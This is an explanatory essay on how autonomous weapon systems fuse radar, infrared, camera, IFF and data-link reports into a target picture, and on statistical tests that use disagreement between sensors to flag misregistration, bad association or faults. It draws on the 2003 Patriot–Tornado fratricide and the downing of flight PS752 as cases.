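# Disagreement between sensors as a sign that an autonomous weapon's target picture is wrong

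## How a weapon builds its target picture and why contradictions in it matter

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. One example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at incoming missiles. It has carried out the whole sequence from search to firing since 1980, according to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). By 2017, at least 89 countries owned automatic air defence systems, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017).

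An autonomous weapon acts on a target picture, which is its current estimate of which objects exist, where they are, how they move and what they are. A computer assembles the picture from radar, cameras, infrared sensors, coded replies from friendly aircraft and reports from other ships, aircraft or missile batteries. These sources sometimes contradict one another. For example, radar may place an aircraft in one spot while a data link places it in another, or a camera classifier may label it a transport while a radar classifier labels it a fighter. A contradiction may mean that the picture is wrong, so the weapon could treat it as a reason to hold fire. Whether it should depends first on what each source can measure.

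### What each source measures

A radar transmits radio pulses and times the echoes. Half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light gives the range, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. Many search radars are two-dimensional sets, which cannot measure altitude, as RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe* points out. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a 1993 chapter by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, explains that an ordinary radar shows an aircraft as a shapeless blob because a typical pulse lasts about a microsecond, in which light travels 300 metres. Closer analysis of the echo can identify a jet engine, because its spinning fan blades shift the frequency of the returning wave in a characteristic way. But this does not identify the aircraft, since different aircraft can use the same engine, as the civilian Boeing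 757 and the military C-17 transport do.

An electro-optical camera records visible light, so it can show shape, colour and markings. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly; the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, carries a laser rangefinder alongside its day camera and thermal sensor. Cameras fail in darkness, fog and smoke. An infrared sensor records heat, so it works at night and through some smoke, but a warm rock and a tank can look much alike at long range. According to SIPRI, the Super aEgis II can detect a human-sized target at 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night. Sentry guns of this type recognise people mainly by heat and motion and cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

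Weather affects these sensors unequally. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a companion chapter from the same 1993 study, explains that radiation passes most easily through particles smaller than its wavelength. Infrared therefore penetrates smoke that blocks the eye, and radar penetrates rain that stops infrared. But longer wavelengths also give less detail, because the resolution of any imaging device depends on the ratio of the wavelength to the size of its optics or antenna. In bad weather, the sensor that still works is often the one least able to identify the object.

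Identification friend or foe, or IFF, uses a coded radio signal to which a cooperating aircraft replies automatically. In the Mark XII system, long the US standard, an interrogator sends pulses at 1.03 gigahertz towards a radar contact, and a transponder on the aircraft replies at 1.09 gigahertz. The encrypted military version, Mode 4, dates from the 1960s. Breaking Defense's *Just like Top Gun* (2020) reports that the Pentagon has since ordered a conversion to Mode 5. The new mode has stronger encryption and fixes known weaknesses in Mode 4, according to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5* by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E.

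Even with newer equipment, a valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is evidence of very little. The aircraft may be hostile, neutral, or friendly with a transponder that is broken or switched off. Several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had switched theirs off when they entered enemy airspace over Vietnam, because they feared that a query would trigger a reply and reveal their position.

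The last source is the off-board track. A track is a continuing estimate of one object's position and motion, built from successive measurements, and an off-board track arrives over a data link from another platform. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability links radars at the level of individual returns, and the National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) describes how this lets a ship fire at targets it cannot detect itself. But the receiver may have no way to check what it receives, much as an artillery crew has to accept a forward observer's report. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, when shells went astray in the Second World War, it was often because an observer had given the target's position correctly relative to himself but reported his own position wrongly.

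### One aircraft, from detection to engagement

A US Navy teaching text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes a single aircraft approaching a cruiser at two in the morning. A passive receiver first picks up a radar emission and compares it with stored examples. This gives a direction and a likely emitter but no distance. Moments later, the long-range search radar registers a faint echo, which gives the range. The receiver then classifies the emission as that of an attack aircraft able to carry anti-ship missiles. As the aircraft gets closer, a three-dimensional radar adds altitude, and repeated measurements give course and speed. The computer can now use this track to predict where the aircraft will be. When the aircraft's radar switches from searching to following a single target, the watch officer takes this as hostile intent under the rules of engagement, the standing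 orders on when to fire. The computer works out an intercept point and the ship launches a missile.

Deciding that the emission and the echo came from the same aircraft is called association, and every later step depends on it. The receiver supplied the identity, the radar supplied the position, and only association links the two. If an airliner had been flying near the same bearing, a wrong association could have attached the attack aircraft's identity to the airliner's position, even with both sensors working perfectly.

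Association requires registration, which means putting all the reports into one coordinate frame and one time base. An airliner covers roughly 250 metres in a second, so two accurate radars whose clocks differ by one second will report positions for it that are about 250 metres apart. Once the computer has associated the reports, it fuses them into a single estimate, with a refined position and an identity label such as friend, neutral, hostile or unknown.

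The label then has to stay with the right object. If an airborne radar follows a plane from takeoff at an enemy airfield, few people would dispute the label "enemy". But the plane may fly behind a mountain, or so close to a friendly aircraft that their echoes merge. When a distinct echo reappears, the radar data cannot show which airfield that aircraft came from.

Automatic weapons go through a shorter version of this sequence. The Phalanx computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its predicted path leads to the ship and whether its speed is within set limits. It does no other identification, and SIPRI notes that IFF is uncommon on close-in guns. These checks are not enough for aircraft at longer range. The US armed services agreed in the early 1990s that no single measurement is enough to identify an enemy aircraft and that a definitive answer requires combining many sources.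 A target picture built this way can contain contradictions, because its sources may disagree.

### Noise, bias, fault and the corrupted picture

Two working sensors will almost never report exactly the same number. One reason is noise, which here means random measurement error whose usual size engineers know and which averages out over time. (The Navy text uses the word more broadly, for any energy that reaches a sensor from something other than the target, including rain echoes and jamming.) Suppose a radar repeatedly measures the range to a fixed mast, and the readings scatter by about 30 metres around the true value. The standard deviation measures that typical scatter. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68 per cent of readings fall within one standard deviation of the true value and about 95 per cent within two. Averaging *n* independent readings divides the standard deviation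 by √*n*, so the average of a hundred such readings has a standard deviation of about 3 metres.

Bias is a steady error, so averaging more readings makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error. If a technician mounts the antenna half a degree out of line, every bearing is half a degree off. At a range of 40 kilometres, that shifts the aircraft's measured position sideways by about 350 metres (40,000 × tan 0.5°), on the same side each time.

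A sensor, link or processing step has a fault when it does not behave as specified. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an RAF Tornado flew with a fault in its Mode 4 IFF that its crew did not know about. A US Patriot air defence system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew fired in what they took to be self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado (Gadsden and Outteridge, 2006).

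The battery had acted on a corrupted picture, meaning a target picture wrong enough to change whether or what the weapon should engage. The fault was in the Tornado's transponder, but the wrong label was in the Patriot system, and the board of inquiry found that Patriot's classification method also had problems. A fault is different from a corrupted picture. The same transponder failure on a training flight at home would have endangered nobody, and a picture can be corrupted while every device works, through bad association or an enemy's deception.

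Any test for a corrupted picture can produce a false alarm, which is a warning about a sound picture, or a missed detection, which is the absence of a warning about a corrupt one. Making a test more sensitive reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Both errors cause deaths in combat, since a weapon that holds fire on a false alarm may let a real attacker through. How much harm each does depends on the situation. *Avoiding Fratricide* contrasts the defence of an aircraft carrier with the layered defence of a wide area. A single attacker can do enormous damage to a carrier, so fighter pilots treat an approaching aircraft as hostile until proven otherwise. In a layered defence, the next layer can catch an intruder, so defenders wait for positive evidence that an aircraft is an enemy.

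### Two inferences

A contradiction can serve as a warning because when two sources report incompatible things about the same object, at least one report is wrong. Disagreement here means a difference between two sources' reports about what the system takes to be the same object. The system can be mistaken about whether the object is the same, so correct reports about two aircraft flying close together can look like a contradiction.

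The difference also has to be larger than noise can explain. If two radars have unrelated errors, each with a standard deviation of 30 metres, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of √(30² + 30²), or about 42 metres. Noise could easily produce a gap of 60 metres, but a gap of 350 metres needs another explanation, such as the crooked antenna.

The remaining premise, that the sources were reporting on the same question, is easier to overlook. In the 1991 Gulf War, Syrian forces on the American side had the same Soviet tanks as Iraqi forces. A camera that identifies a Soviet-built tank and a data link that marks it as friendly may both be right, because the camera reports the tank's type and the data link reports its allegiance. Likewise, an unanswered IFF query does not contradict a pilot who recognises a friendly aircraft by eye, because the lack of a reply is not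 a report that the aircraft is an enemy.

Even when all of this holds, a contradiction does not show which source is wrong or whether the error is serious enough to corrupt the picture. For example, an aircraft 350 metres from its reported position may well be the right aircraft.

The other inference is that if the sources agree, the picture is probably right. This depends on the sources erring independently, so that an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely. Suppose each of two classifiers mislabels one aircraft in twenty. If their errors are independent, both mislabel the same aircraft only once in 400 cases (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). If every error comes from a shared cause, such as a decoy that fools both, both mislabel one aircraft in twenty, and the second classifier adds nothing. The weapon's own data look the same in either case. Military practice already shows some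 awareness of this problem. The Danish manual that Sari cites calls for several, preferably independent, types of intelligence behind a target.

### When no person checks the picture

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares autonomous weapons with software that only advises people. If advisory software mistakes a civilian for a combatant, harm follows only if someone acts on the output, whereas an autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake attacks the civilian "unless something prevents the attack". The same equipment can work either way. Patriot, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages the selected target independently.

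A human operator is an unreliable safeguard, as the Tornado case shows. But an operator can notice something odd that no designer foresaw, whereas a weapon on its own registers only the contradictions its software tests for. Some weapons act too fast for anyone to check the target picture. An active protection system shoots down rockets aimed at a tank, and SIPRI cites an estimate that one with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away. Any automatic check on the picture must also fit within that time.

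The quality of the picture is also a legal matter. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the people who plan an attack or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and individuation, which means confirming that the object about to be struck is the one considered in the other steps. An operator can settle the legal characterisation in advance by approving a category of target. The machine must do at least part of the reliability assessment and individuation, because there is no particular object to assess when the operator activates the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross maintains that people must make the legal determinations before activation. Sari answers that a weapon which matches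 sensor data to a stored profile at a set level of confidence is already performing part of the verification, and that the technical and legal parts cannot be cleanly separated.

Weapons differ in how much depends on the machine's part in building the target picture. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area, compares radar emissions with a library of hostile air defence radars and dives on a match. The emission is the feature that defines the target category, so the match needs little interpretation, but the process Sari describes has no second source that could contradict it. The SPICE-250, a guided munition with automatic target recognition, compares camera images with learned features that are proxies for the legally relevant ones. Its reliability depends on how well those features correspond to what makes an object a lawful target, and a different kind of sensor could expose a mistake.

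Sari considers the credibility of intelligence hard to assess automatically because the judgement is usually qualitative. A computer can calculate one part of it, however, which is the disagreement between sensors. It is difficult to establish from public sources how many fielded weapons do this. In 2017, SIPRI found little information on whether deployed systems detect their own faults, and those that did seemed to catch only basic or external problems. Its example was the SW-4, an optionally piloted aircraft that could recognise an engine failure, a dangerous loss of rotor lift or a lost data link.

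## What counts as disagreement between sensors

Two sources can disagree about whether an object exists, where it is, how it is moving, what type of object it is and whose side it is on. Suppose a ship's radar reports an aircraft 20 kilometres away. If an infrared sensor points at the same patch of clear sky and detects nothing, the two sensors disagree about existence, and the radar echo may have come from a flock of birds. If a nearby destroyer sends a track that puts the aircraft 2 kilometres further north, the two ships disagree about position. They may also agree on position but disagree about motion, if one track shows the aircraft flying past and the other shows it turning towards the first ship. Sources disagree about type if a camera classifier labels the aircraft a business jet but the engine signature in the radar echo matches a fighter's. They disagree about allegiance if one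 platform labels the aircraft friendly because it answered an IFF query and another labels it hostile because it took off from an enemy airfield.

Positions and motions are numbers, so a computer can subtract one report from the other, and a statistical test can show whether the gap is larger than noise would produce. To compare labels, the computer needs rules for which ones exclude each other. "Airliner" and "Boeing 737" are compatible, because one is more specific than the other, but "airliner" and "cruise missile" are not. The consequences of errors also differ, because a position error of 2 kilometres may do no harm if only one aircraft is in the area, whereas a wrong allegiance label can make a friend a target even when the rest of the picture is right.

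### When a sensor detects nothing

If a radar reports an aircraft at short range in clear air and an infrared sensor detects nothing, the two sensors disagree, because the infrared sensor would almost certainly have detected an aircraft there. In thick cloud, the infrared sensor would have detected nothing whether or not an aircraft was there, so its result does not contradict the radar.

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, puts numbers on this. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) gives the formula for a sensor that has looked and found nothing:

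P(present | no detection) = (1 − Pd) × prior ÷ [(1 − Pd) × prior + (1 − Pfa) × (1 − prior)]

The prior is the probability that the aircraft was there before the sensor looked. Pd is the chance that the sensor detects an aircraft that is there, and Pfa is the chance that it reports one that isn't. Suppose the radar track makes the prior 90 per cent and Pfa is 1 per cent. In clear air, where Pd is 95 per cent, the blank result cuts the probability of an aircraft to about 31 per cent. In cloud, where Pd is 5 per cent, the probability falls only to just under 90 per cent.

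A sensor's failure to detect an object is informative only if the system knows what the sensor could have detected. *Split Happens!* (2022), a paper on tracking several objects at once, treats a missing detection as evidence that the object is outside the sensor's field of view. *Active Object Tracking using Context Estimation* (2019) similarly assigns one probability to a robot's camera detecting nothing when the target is inside its field of view and another when the target is outside it.

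In practice, the system may have only a rough estimate of the area a sensor covers. Common fusion methods become unreliable when sensors cover different areas, according to *Distributed multi-view multi-target tracking based on CPHD filtering* (2020), and the problem is harder when obstacles make the coverage uncertain. Drifting smoke or a hill missing from its map causes the same difficulty for a weapon. Its software will register contradictions that don't exist if it fails to account for haze, and will dismiss real ones if it assumes haze that isn't there.

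### What a missing IFF reply means

To fake a valid reply to an encrypted IFF query, an enemy would need both the right equipment and the current code, so a reply is strong evidence of a friend. A missing reply has many possible causes besides an enemy:

- The aircraft is civilian and has no military transponder.
- The transponder has failed, or the crew has switched it off or left it in standby.
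- The pilot has selected the wrong code or is using an expired one, as an encyclopedia article on Fandom points out.
- Two aircraft are flying close together and their replies overlap. Mode 5 transponders each wait a random time before replying, which prevents this.
- Terrain blocks the line of sight between the interrogator and the aircraft.
- The interrogator is not working. In a US exercise in June 2013, the Navy's Aegis air defence system could not come online at first, because the published start-up procedure for its Mode 5 interrogator was wrong, according to DOT&E.
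- Another platform received the reply but could not pass it on. In the same exercise, some command systems could not send Mode 5 identities directly over Link 16, a military data link, because the services had not implemented the message standard consistently.

Suppose 1,000 aircraft pass through a defended area, of which 600 are friendly military aircraft, 350 are civilian and 50 are enemy. Suppose also that friendly aircraft reply correctly to the encrypted query 90 per cent of the time, civilian aircraft never reply, and enemy aircraft produce a valid reply once in a thousand attempts. About 540 aircraft reply, almost all of them friendly. Of the 460 that don't reply, 350 are civilian, 60 are friendly and 50 are enemy. A missing reply therefore raises the probability that an aircraft is an enemy from 5 per cent to only about 11 per cent. A weapon that fired at every aircraft that didn't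 reply would attack 410 friendly and civilian aircraft, about eight for each enemy.

The chance that a silent aircraft is an enemy depends heavily on the mix of aircraft. With the same equipment, no civilians, and equal numbers of friends and enemies, a silent aircraft would be an enemy about 91 per cent of the time. An older US Navy text on ibiblio describes how British radar operators in the Second World War treated aircraft without the new IFF signal as hostile. That inference is sound only if every friendly aircraft carries a working IFF set and nobody else is flying.

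Repeating the query may work if overlapping replies caused the silence, but an aircraft with an expired code will fail every time. In that case, five unanswered queries are no more informative than one. Mode 5 removes one cause of silence with a "lethal interrogation", a last query before firing that a transponder answers even in standby. DOT&E found in the 2013 exercise that both Patriot and Aegis needed to make better use of it.

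A missing reply comes closer to a contradiction in one situation, when an aircraft has answered every query for, say, ten minutes and then stops. Its transponder and code were working, so the change needs an explanation, such as a sudden failure or a track that has jumped to a different aircraft.

### One frame and one clock

Two position reports can be compared only after registration. The review *Radar networks* (2020) lists the main sources of registration error as unsynchronised clocks, uncertainty about where the radars are and which way they point, and biases in their measurements.

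The effect of a misalignment grows with distance. An error of 1 degree shifts a target at 20 kilometres sideways by about 350 metres, and a target at 100 kilometres by about 1.7 kilometres. If the two reports are too far apart for the software to match them, it starts a second, "ghost" track, as *On Universal Sensor Registration* (2018) explains. The position error then looks like a disagreement about how many aircraft there are.

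Registration also deteriorates. Temperature changes, mechanical wear and firmware updates can shift a sensor's parameters, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies gradual drift as a particular danger, because the system keeps running while its sensors become less consistent. If every target is shifted by the same angle, that suggests a misaligned radar, since a wrong match usually affects only the objects involved.

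Clock errors do most harm when something is moving fast. *Efficient representation of 3D spatial data for defense-related applications* (2025) makes this point about sensors on fast-moving platforms. If an off-board track arrives 4 seconds after the measurement behind it, an airliner flying at 250 metres per second has moved a kilometre, so two ships can appear to disagree even if both measured its position perfectly. If the message includes the time of measurement, the computer can project the track forward, but the projection will be wrong if the aircraft has turned.

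The time attached to a track can mislead. *From Radio Measurements to Sensing Services* (2026), a paper on tracking drones with radio networks, notes that when a system has kept a track alive, a detection time alone does not give the age of the latest observation behind it. A local radar may find empty sky at the reported position because the platform that reported it lost the aircraft some time ago.

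Engineers can estimate registration errors by having several sensors follow the same object. *Optimal Estimation of Sensor Biases for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Data Fusion* (2017) suggests using a civilian aeroplane as the reference target and calculates each sensor's steady error in range and direction from the noisy measurements. With only two sensors, engineers can measure how far the sensors are misaligned with each other but can't tell which one is wrong. *On Universal Sensor Registration* finds that three or more sensors can identify the misaligned one in practical cases.

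*Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) shows the procedure on a road. The researchers looked for the shift, rotation and clock offset that best aligned a radar's detections with those of a laser scanner on a car and with satellite positions. Registration and association depend on each other, because the researchers had to decide which detections belonged together before they could align them, and had to allow matches up to 4 metres apart to tolerate the radar's initial misalignment.

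### One object

Any comparison also depends on association, and a wrong match can make working sensors appear to contradict each other. Suppose a helicopter hovers 3 kilometres from a ship and an airliner flies 15 kilometres behind it on the same bearing. Because the camera gives little indication of distance, the software may match the camera's image of the helicopter to the radar echo from the airliner. The target picture then contains an object that looks like a helicopter and flies at 250 metres per second. Both sensors are working correctly, so a system that ignored one of them would lose good information.

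A wrong association can also hide a disagreement. Suppose a fighter is flying 500 metres behind an airliner. The ship's radar separates the two echoes, but an off-board source sends only one track, labelled civilian. The two sources really do disagree about whether a second aircraft exists. If the software assigns both echoes to the single track, it hides that disagreement. The fighter then gets the civilian label or, if a hostile label arrives later, the airliner gets that one.

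Misalignment and bad association can combine to produce agreement. Two aircraft might be side by side, 350 metres apart and 20 kilometres from a ship whose radar is 1 degree out of line. The radar detects only the left-hand aircraft and places it where the right-hand one is. Another ship detects only the right-hand aircraft and reports its position correctly. The two reports match almost exactly, although they describe different aircraft.

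A gate is the greatest distance at which software will match two reports. A narrow gate splits one aircraft into two tracks whenever registration is poor, and a wide gate merges neighbouring aircraft. A weapon that receives finished tracks over a data link has less control over the gate's size because, as *From Radio Measurements to Sensing Services* points out, tracks reflect the association decisions used to make them. The receiving computer can't separate two aircraft that another ship has merged unless it also gets the original measurements.

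### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases used by US forces in Iraq, and it was expecting a counterattack. The missiles that hit the airliner came from a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radars, stationed west of the city.

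Iran's investigators attributed the mistake to registration. According to their *Factual Report* of July 2020, the crew failed to realign the system with north, so every target appeared 107 degrees away from its true direction. The final report in March 2021 put the error at 105 degrees. Janes noticed another inconsistency in the July report, which gave the airliner's false bearing as 52 degrees in the text and 56 degrees on the map. This bearing makes more sense as the airliner's apparent course than as the direction from which it seemed to approach, which is how Janes read it. Subtracting 107 degrees from 52 gives 305, or north-west, the direction the airliner was flying.

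The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), written by a forensic team with access to classified intelligence, concluded that a misalignment was likely. The misalignment would have made the airliner appear to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq, instead of from the airport in the south-east. But the team doubted Iran's explanation that the error arose when the crew moved the launcher 100 metres at 04:54, since such vehicles don't normally need recalibrating after a short move. *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021) says that Canada's Transportation Safety Board found the misalignment plausible but that Iran had provided no evidence for it. Iran has not given outside investigators access to the launcher's recorders.

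If the account is right, the error was hard to notice from inside the vehicle. Rotating the whole picture around the launcher shifts the displayed position of an aircraft 10 kilometres away by almost 16 kilometres, but the aircraft's range, speed and height stay the same, and an approaching aircraft still appears to approach. The experts the Canadian team consulted said the operator should still have been able to tell a climbing airliner from an incoming cruise missile, although they did not know exactly how this launcher displayed altitude.

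The launcher's other equipment could have helped identify the airliner but probably would not have exposed the misalignment. Some Tor-M1s carry a television camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark. But its bearings would presumably have relied on the same faulty north reference as the radar's, so the two would have matched. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian IFF sets are known to send their queries in a different frequency band from civilian transponders. The Canadian team could not establish whether the launcher had such a set. If it did, the lack of a reply would not have been evidence that the airliner was hostile.

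The air defence command could have exposed the error because it had direction data from other sources. The airliner's flight plan had gone to the air defence coordination centre and the military had cleared the departure, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020). According to Iran's final report, a joint civil-military centre was also receiving civilian radar data. The Canadian team concluded that the command's direction data would probably not have matched the launcher's display. Iran's investigators and the Canadian team agreed that the misalignment need not have led to a shootdown if other safeguards had worked.

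Earlier flights could have served as reference targets for the same comparison. Nine airliners had left the airport since midnight, four of them after the launcher's reported move. A misaligned launcher would have shown all their bearings off by the same angle, which noise or a single wrong match could not cause. The Canadian team therefore judged that the command had very likely missed many chances to find the error.

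That conclusion depends partly on when the radar was running. Iran says the launcher was in standby until 06:07, which the Canadian team found hard to believe on a night of maximum alert. If that is true and standby meant the radar was off, flight 752, which took off at 06:12, was the first departure the launcher could have tracked after its move. By Iran's account, the operator tried to report the target at 06:14:19, but the message never reached the coordination centre, and he fired 20 seconds later.

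## Telling disagreement from ordinary noise

Suppose a ship's radar and its infrared sensor are following the same aircraft, and engineers have already aligned the two. The standard deviation of the bearing errors is 3 milliradians for the radar and 0.5 for the infrared sensor. (A milliradian is about 0.06 degrees, or 20 metres sideways at a range of 20 kilometres.) If the errors are independent, the difference between the two bearings has a standard deviation of √(3² + 0.5²), or about 3.04 milliradians. Almost all of that comes from the radar, so a more precise infrared sensor would barely improve the comparison.

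A residual is the difference between a measurement and the value that another sensor or a model predicts for it. To judge a residual, the computer divides it by its expected standard deviation. A residual of 6 milliradians is 1.97 standard deviations, and noise alone produces one at least that large about once in 20 comparisons. Doubling the residual to 12 milliradians, or 3.95 standard deviations, makes it some 600 times rarer, at about once in 12,600 comparisons.

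The designer still has to choose the threshold for raising an alarm. At three standard deviations, or 9.1 milliradians, noise crosses the threshold in 0.27 per cent of comparisons. With ten independent comparisons a second, that means a false alarm about every 37 seconds for a single aircraft. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations reduces this to one about every 26 minutes but makes the test less sensitive. A single comparison detects a 12-milliradian radar error 83 per cent of the time at the lower threshold and 48 per cent at the higher one.

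### Several measurements at once

Sensors usually report more than a bearing, and two gaps that are each too small to raise an alarm can raise one when combined. Suppose both sensors also measure elevation, with the same errors as before, and their reports differ by 7.5 milliradians in each direction. Each gap is about 2.5 standard deviations, which is below a three-sigma threshold. The computer can square the two standardised gaps and add them, which gives 12.2. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, this sum has a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each measurement. Noise alone pushes the sum above 11.8 only 0.27 per cent of the time, the same false-alarm rate as before, so a sum of 12.2 raises an alarm.

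Simple addition fails when the errors in two quantities tend to go together. For example, a track that overestimates an aircraft's speed will usually also place it too far ahead. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this. Its square is

d² = rᵀS⁻¹r

where r is the list of residuals and S is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each residual varies and how they vary together. For two standardised residuals z₁ and z₂ with correlation ρ, this becomes (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²).

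Suppose the correlation ρ between position and speed differences is 0.8, and one track places an aircraft two standard deviations ahead of where another track places it. If the first track also shows the aircraft flying two standard deviations faster, the squared statistical distance d² between the tracks is 4.4, which noise exceeds about 11 per cent of the time. If it shows the aircraft flying two standard deviations slower, d² is 40, which noise exceeds about once in 500 million comparisons. The individual gaps are the same size in both cases, but ordinary tracking errors almost never produce the second combination.

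The threshold has to rise with the number of measurements, because each one adds noise. For a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it is 6.6 for one measurement, 9.2 for two and 16.8 for six. Combining measurements can therefore hide a fault that affects only one of them. A bearing gap of 9.5 milliradians contributes 9.8 to d², which is above the 6.6 threshold for bearing alone. If the test also includes five fault-free measurements that contribute about 5 in total, d² is about 14.8, below the 16.8 needed to raise an alarm.

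### Comparing a measurement with a prediction

Two sensors rarely measure at the same instant, so most tracking software compares each new measurement with a prediction. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of an object's position and velocity, and of the uncertainty in both. It projects the estimate forward to the time of the next measurement, predicts that measurement, and then corrects the estimate using the actual one. The residual between the actual and predicted measurements is called the innovation.

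The normalised innovation squared, or NIS, is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the innovation. The innovation's covariance matrix S combines the uncertainty of the prediction with the noise of the sensor. If the filter predicts a bearing with a standard deviation of 1 milliradian, and the noise is 3 milliradians for the radar and 0.5 for the infrared sensor, radar innovations should have a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or 3.16 milliradians, and infrared ones √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12. An innovation of 6 milliradians is therefore unremarkable from the radar, where it gives a NIS of 3.6, but unusual from the infrared sensor, where it gives 28.8.

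If the filter's model is right, the average NIS equals the number of measured quantities, and engineers can check this without knowing where the object really was. *Schur-Neural KF* (2026) reports a close match in 1,500 simulated runs of a small wheeled vehicle. Its filter had an average NIS of 1.945, where theory predicts 2, and 99.12 per cent of values fell below the 99 per cent threshold. The researchers then used the NIS to reject faulty bearings. Those faults were 9 to 11 standard deviations, equivalent to at least 27 milliradians for the ship's radar, so the experiment gives little evidence about smaller ones.

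The NIS can miss a steady fault. If the radar is the filter's only source and develops a constant bias of 3 milliradians, the track moves 3 milliradians sideways, the predictions move with it, and the innovations average zero again. A second sensor makes the fault detectable, but this test alone can't identify which sensor is faulty. The filter gives far more weight to the more precise infrared sensor, so the track stays close to the infrared bearings. The radar's innovations then average 2.9 milliradians whether the radar or the infrared sensor has the bias, and only the sign differs.

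A low NIS can also mean that the filter's prediction is very uncertain. If the ship loses sight of the aircraft for 20 seconds, the prediction becomes so uncertain that almost any measurement is compatible with it. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) handles this by suspending new fault declarations when the uncertainty passes a limit and marking the data as temporarily uninformative. A weapon would need a similar rule, since it could otherwise treat a low NIS as evidence that its sensors agree when the prediction is too uncertain to show whether they do.

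### What the matching step removes

Tracking software uses the same statistic to decide whether two reports belong to the same object, and this interferes with its use as a warning. *Improvement in Track-to-Track Association from using an Adaptive Threshold* (Stone, Tran and Williams, 2009) takes as its benchmark a conventional method that does not match two tracks if noise would produce a distance that large only 0.3 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly a three-sigma test. A disagreement alarm set at the same level will almost never sound, because the software will already have classified any two tracks that disagree that strongly as different aircraft.

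Widening the gate would let the software match contradictory reports and then detect the contradiction, but it also causes wrong matches. In simulations by Stone and colleagues, two systems tracked 40 targets and each detected between 50 and 90 per cent of them. Except when both systems detected 90 per cent, the 0.3 per cent threshold did substantially worse than one that adapted to the density of targets, because a loose gate tends to pair a track with a neighbour when its true partner is missing.

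Reports that pass the gate look more consistent than the sensors really are, because the gate discards the largest discrepancies. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) calculates the size of this effect. With two measured quantities and a gate that accepts 95 per cent of valid measurements, the average NIS of the accepted ones is 1.685, compared with 2 without a gate. If two candidates fall inside the gate and the software picks the closer, the average drops to 0.91, and with ten candidates it drops to 0.19. These figures come from an idealised case in which every candidate has the same error distribution, but they suggest that sources will seem most consistent in a crowded sky, where a wrong match is also most likely.

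A weapon can partly compensate by counting what the matching step rejects. If the radar holds a track that a working infrared sensor ought to see, and the infrared sensor holds an unmatched track slightly to one side, that is evidence of disagreement even though the software has never compared the two as one object. The weapon can also look for biases too small to make the matching step reject a report, but this requires more than one comparison.

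### Small biases that persist

A steady radar bias of 3 milliradians is slightly less than one standard deviation of the difference, so a three-sigma test on a single comparison detects it only about 2 per cent of the time. The average of 25 independent comparisons has a standard deviation of 3.04 ÷ √25, or 0.61 milliradians, which makes the same bias almost five standard deviations. A three-sigma test on the average detects it about 97 per cent of the time. At ten comparisons a second, collecting all 25 takes 2.5 seconds.

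Averaging over a fixed window works best if the designer knows how long to wait. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids that choice by keeping a running total. After each comparison, the computer expresses the difference in standard deviations, subtracts a small allowance and adds the result to the total. If the total falls below zero, the computer resets it to zero. A second total does the same for differences in the opposite direction, and the computer raises an alarm when either total passes a threshold. With an allowance of 0.5, noise alone makes the total drift downwards, while a bias of one standard deviation makes it climb by about 0.5 each time. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, recommends setting the allowance to half the bias the designer wants to catch, because this finds a bias of that size soonest for a given rate of false alarms.

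The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares a three-sigma test with a CUSUM that has an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. The chapter gives its figures as numbers of comparisons, and the table converts them to seconds for the radar and infrared example, at ten comparisons a second.

| Steady bias (milliradians) | Average time to alarm, three-sigma test | Average time to alarm, CUSUM |
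|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 37 s | 47 s |
| 1.5 | 16 s | 3.8 s |
| 3 | 4.4 s | 1.0 s |
| 6 | 0.6 s | 0.4 s |
| 9 | 0.20 s | 0.26 s |
| 12 | 0.12 s | 0.20 s |

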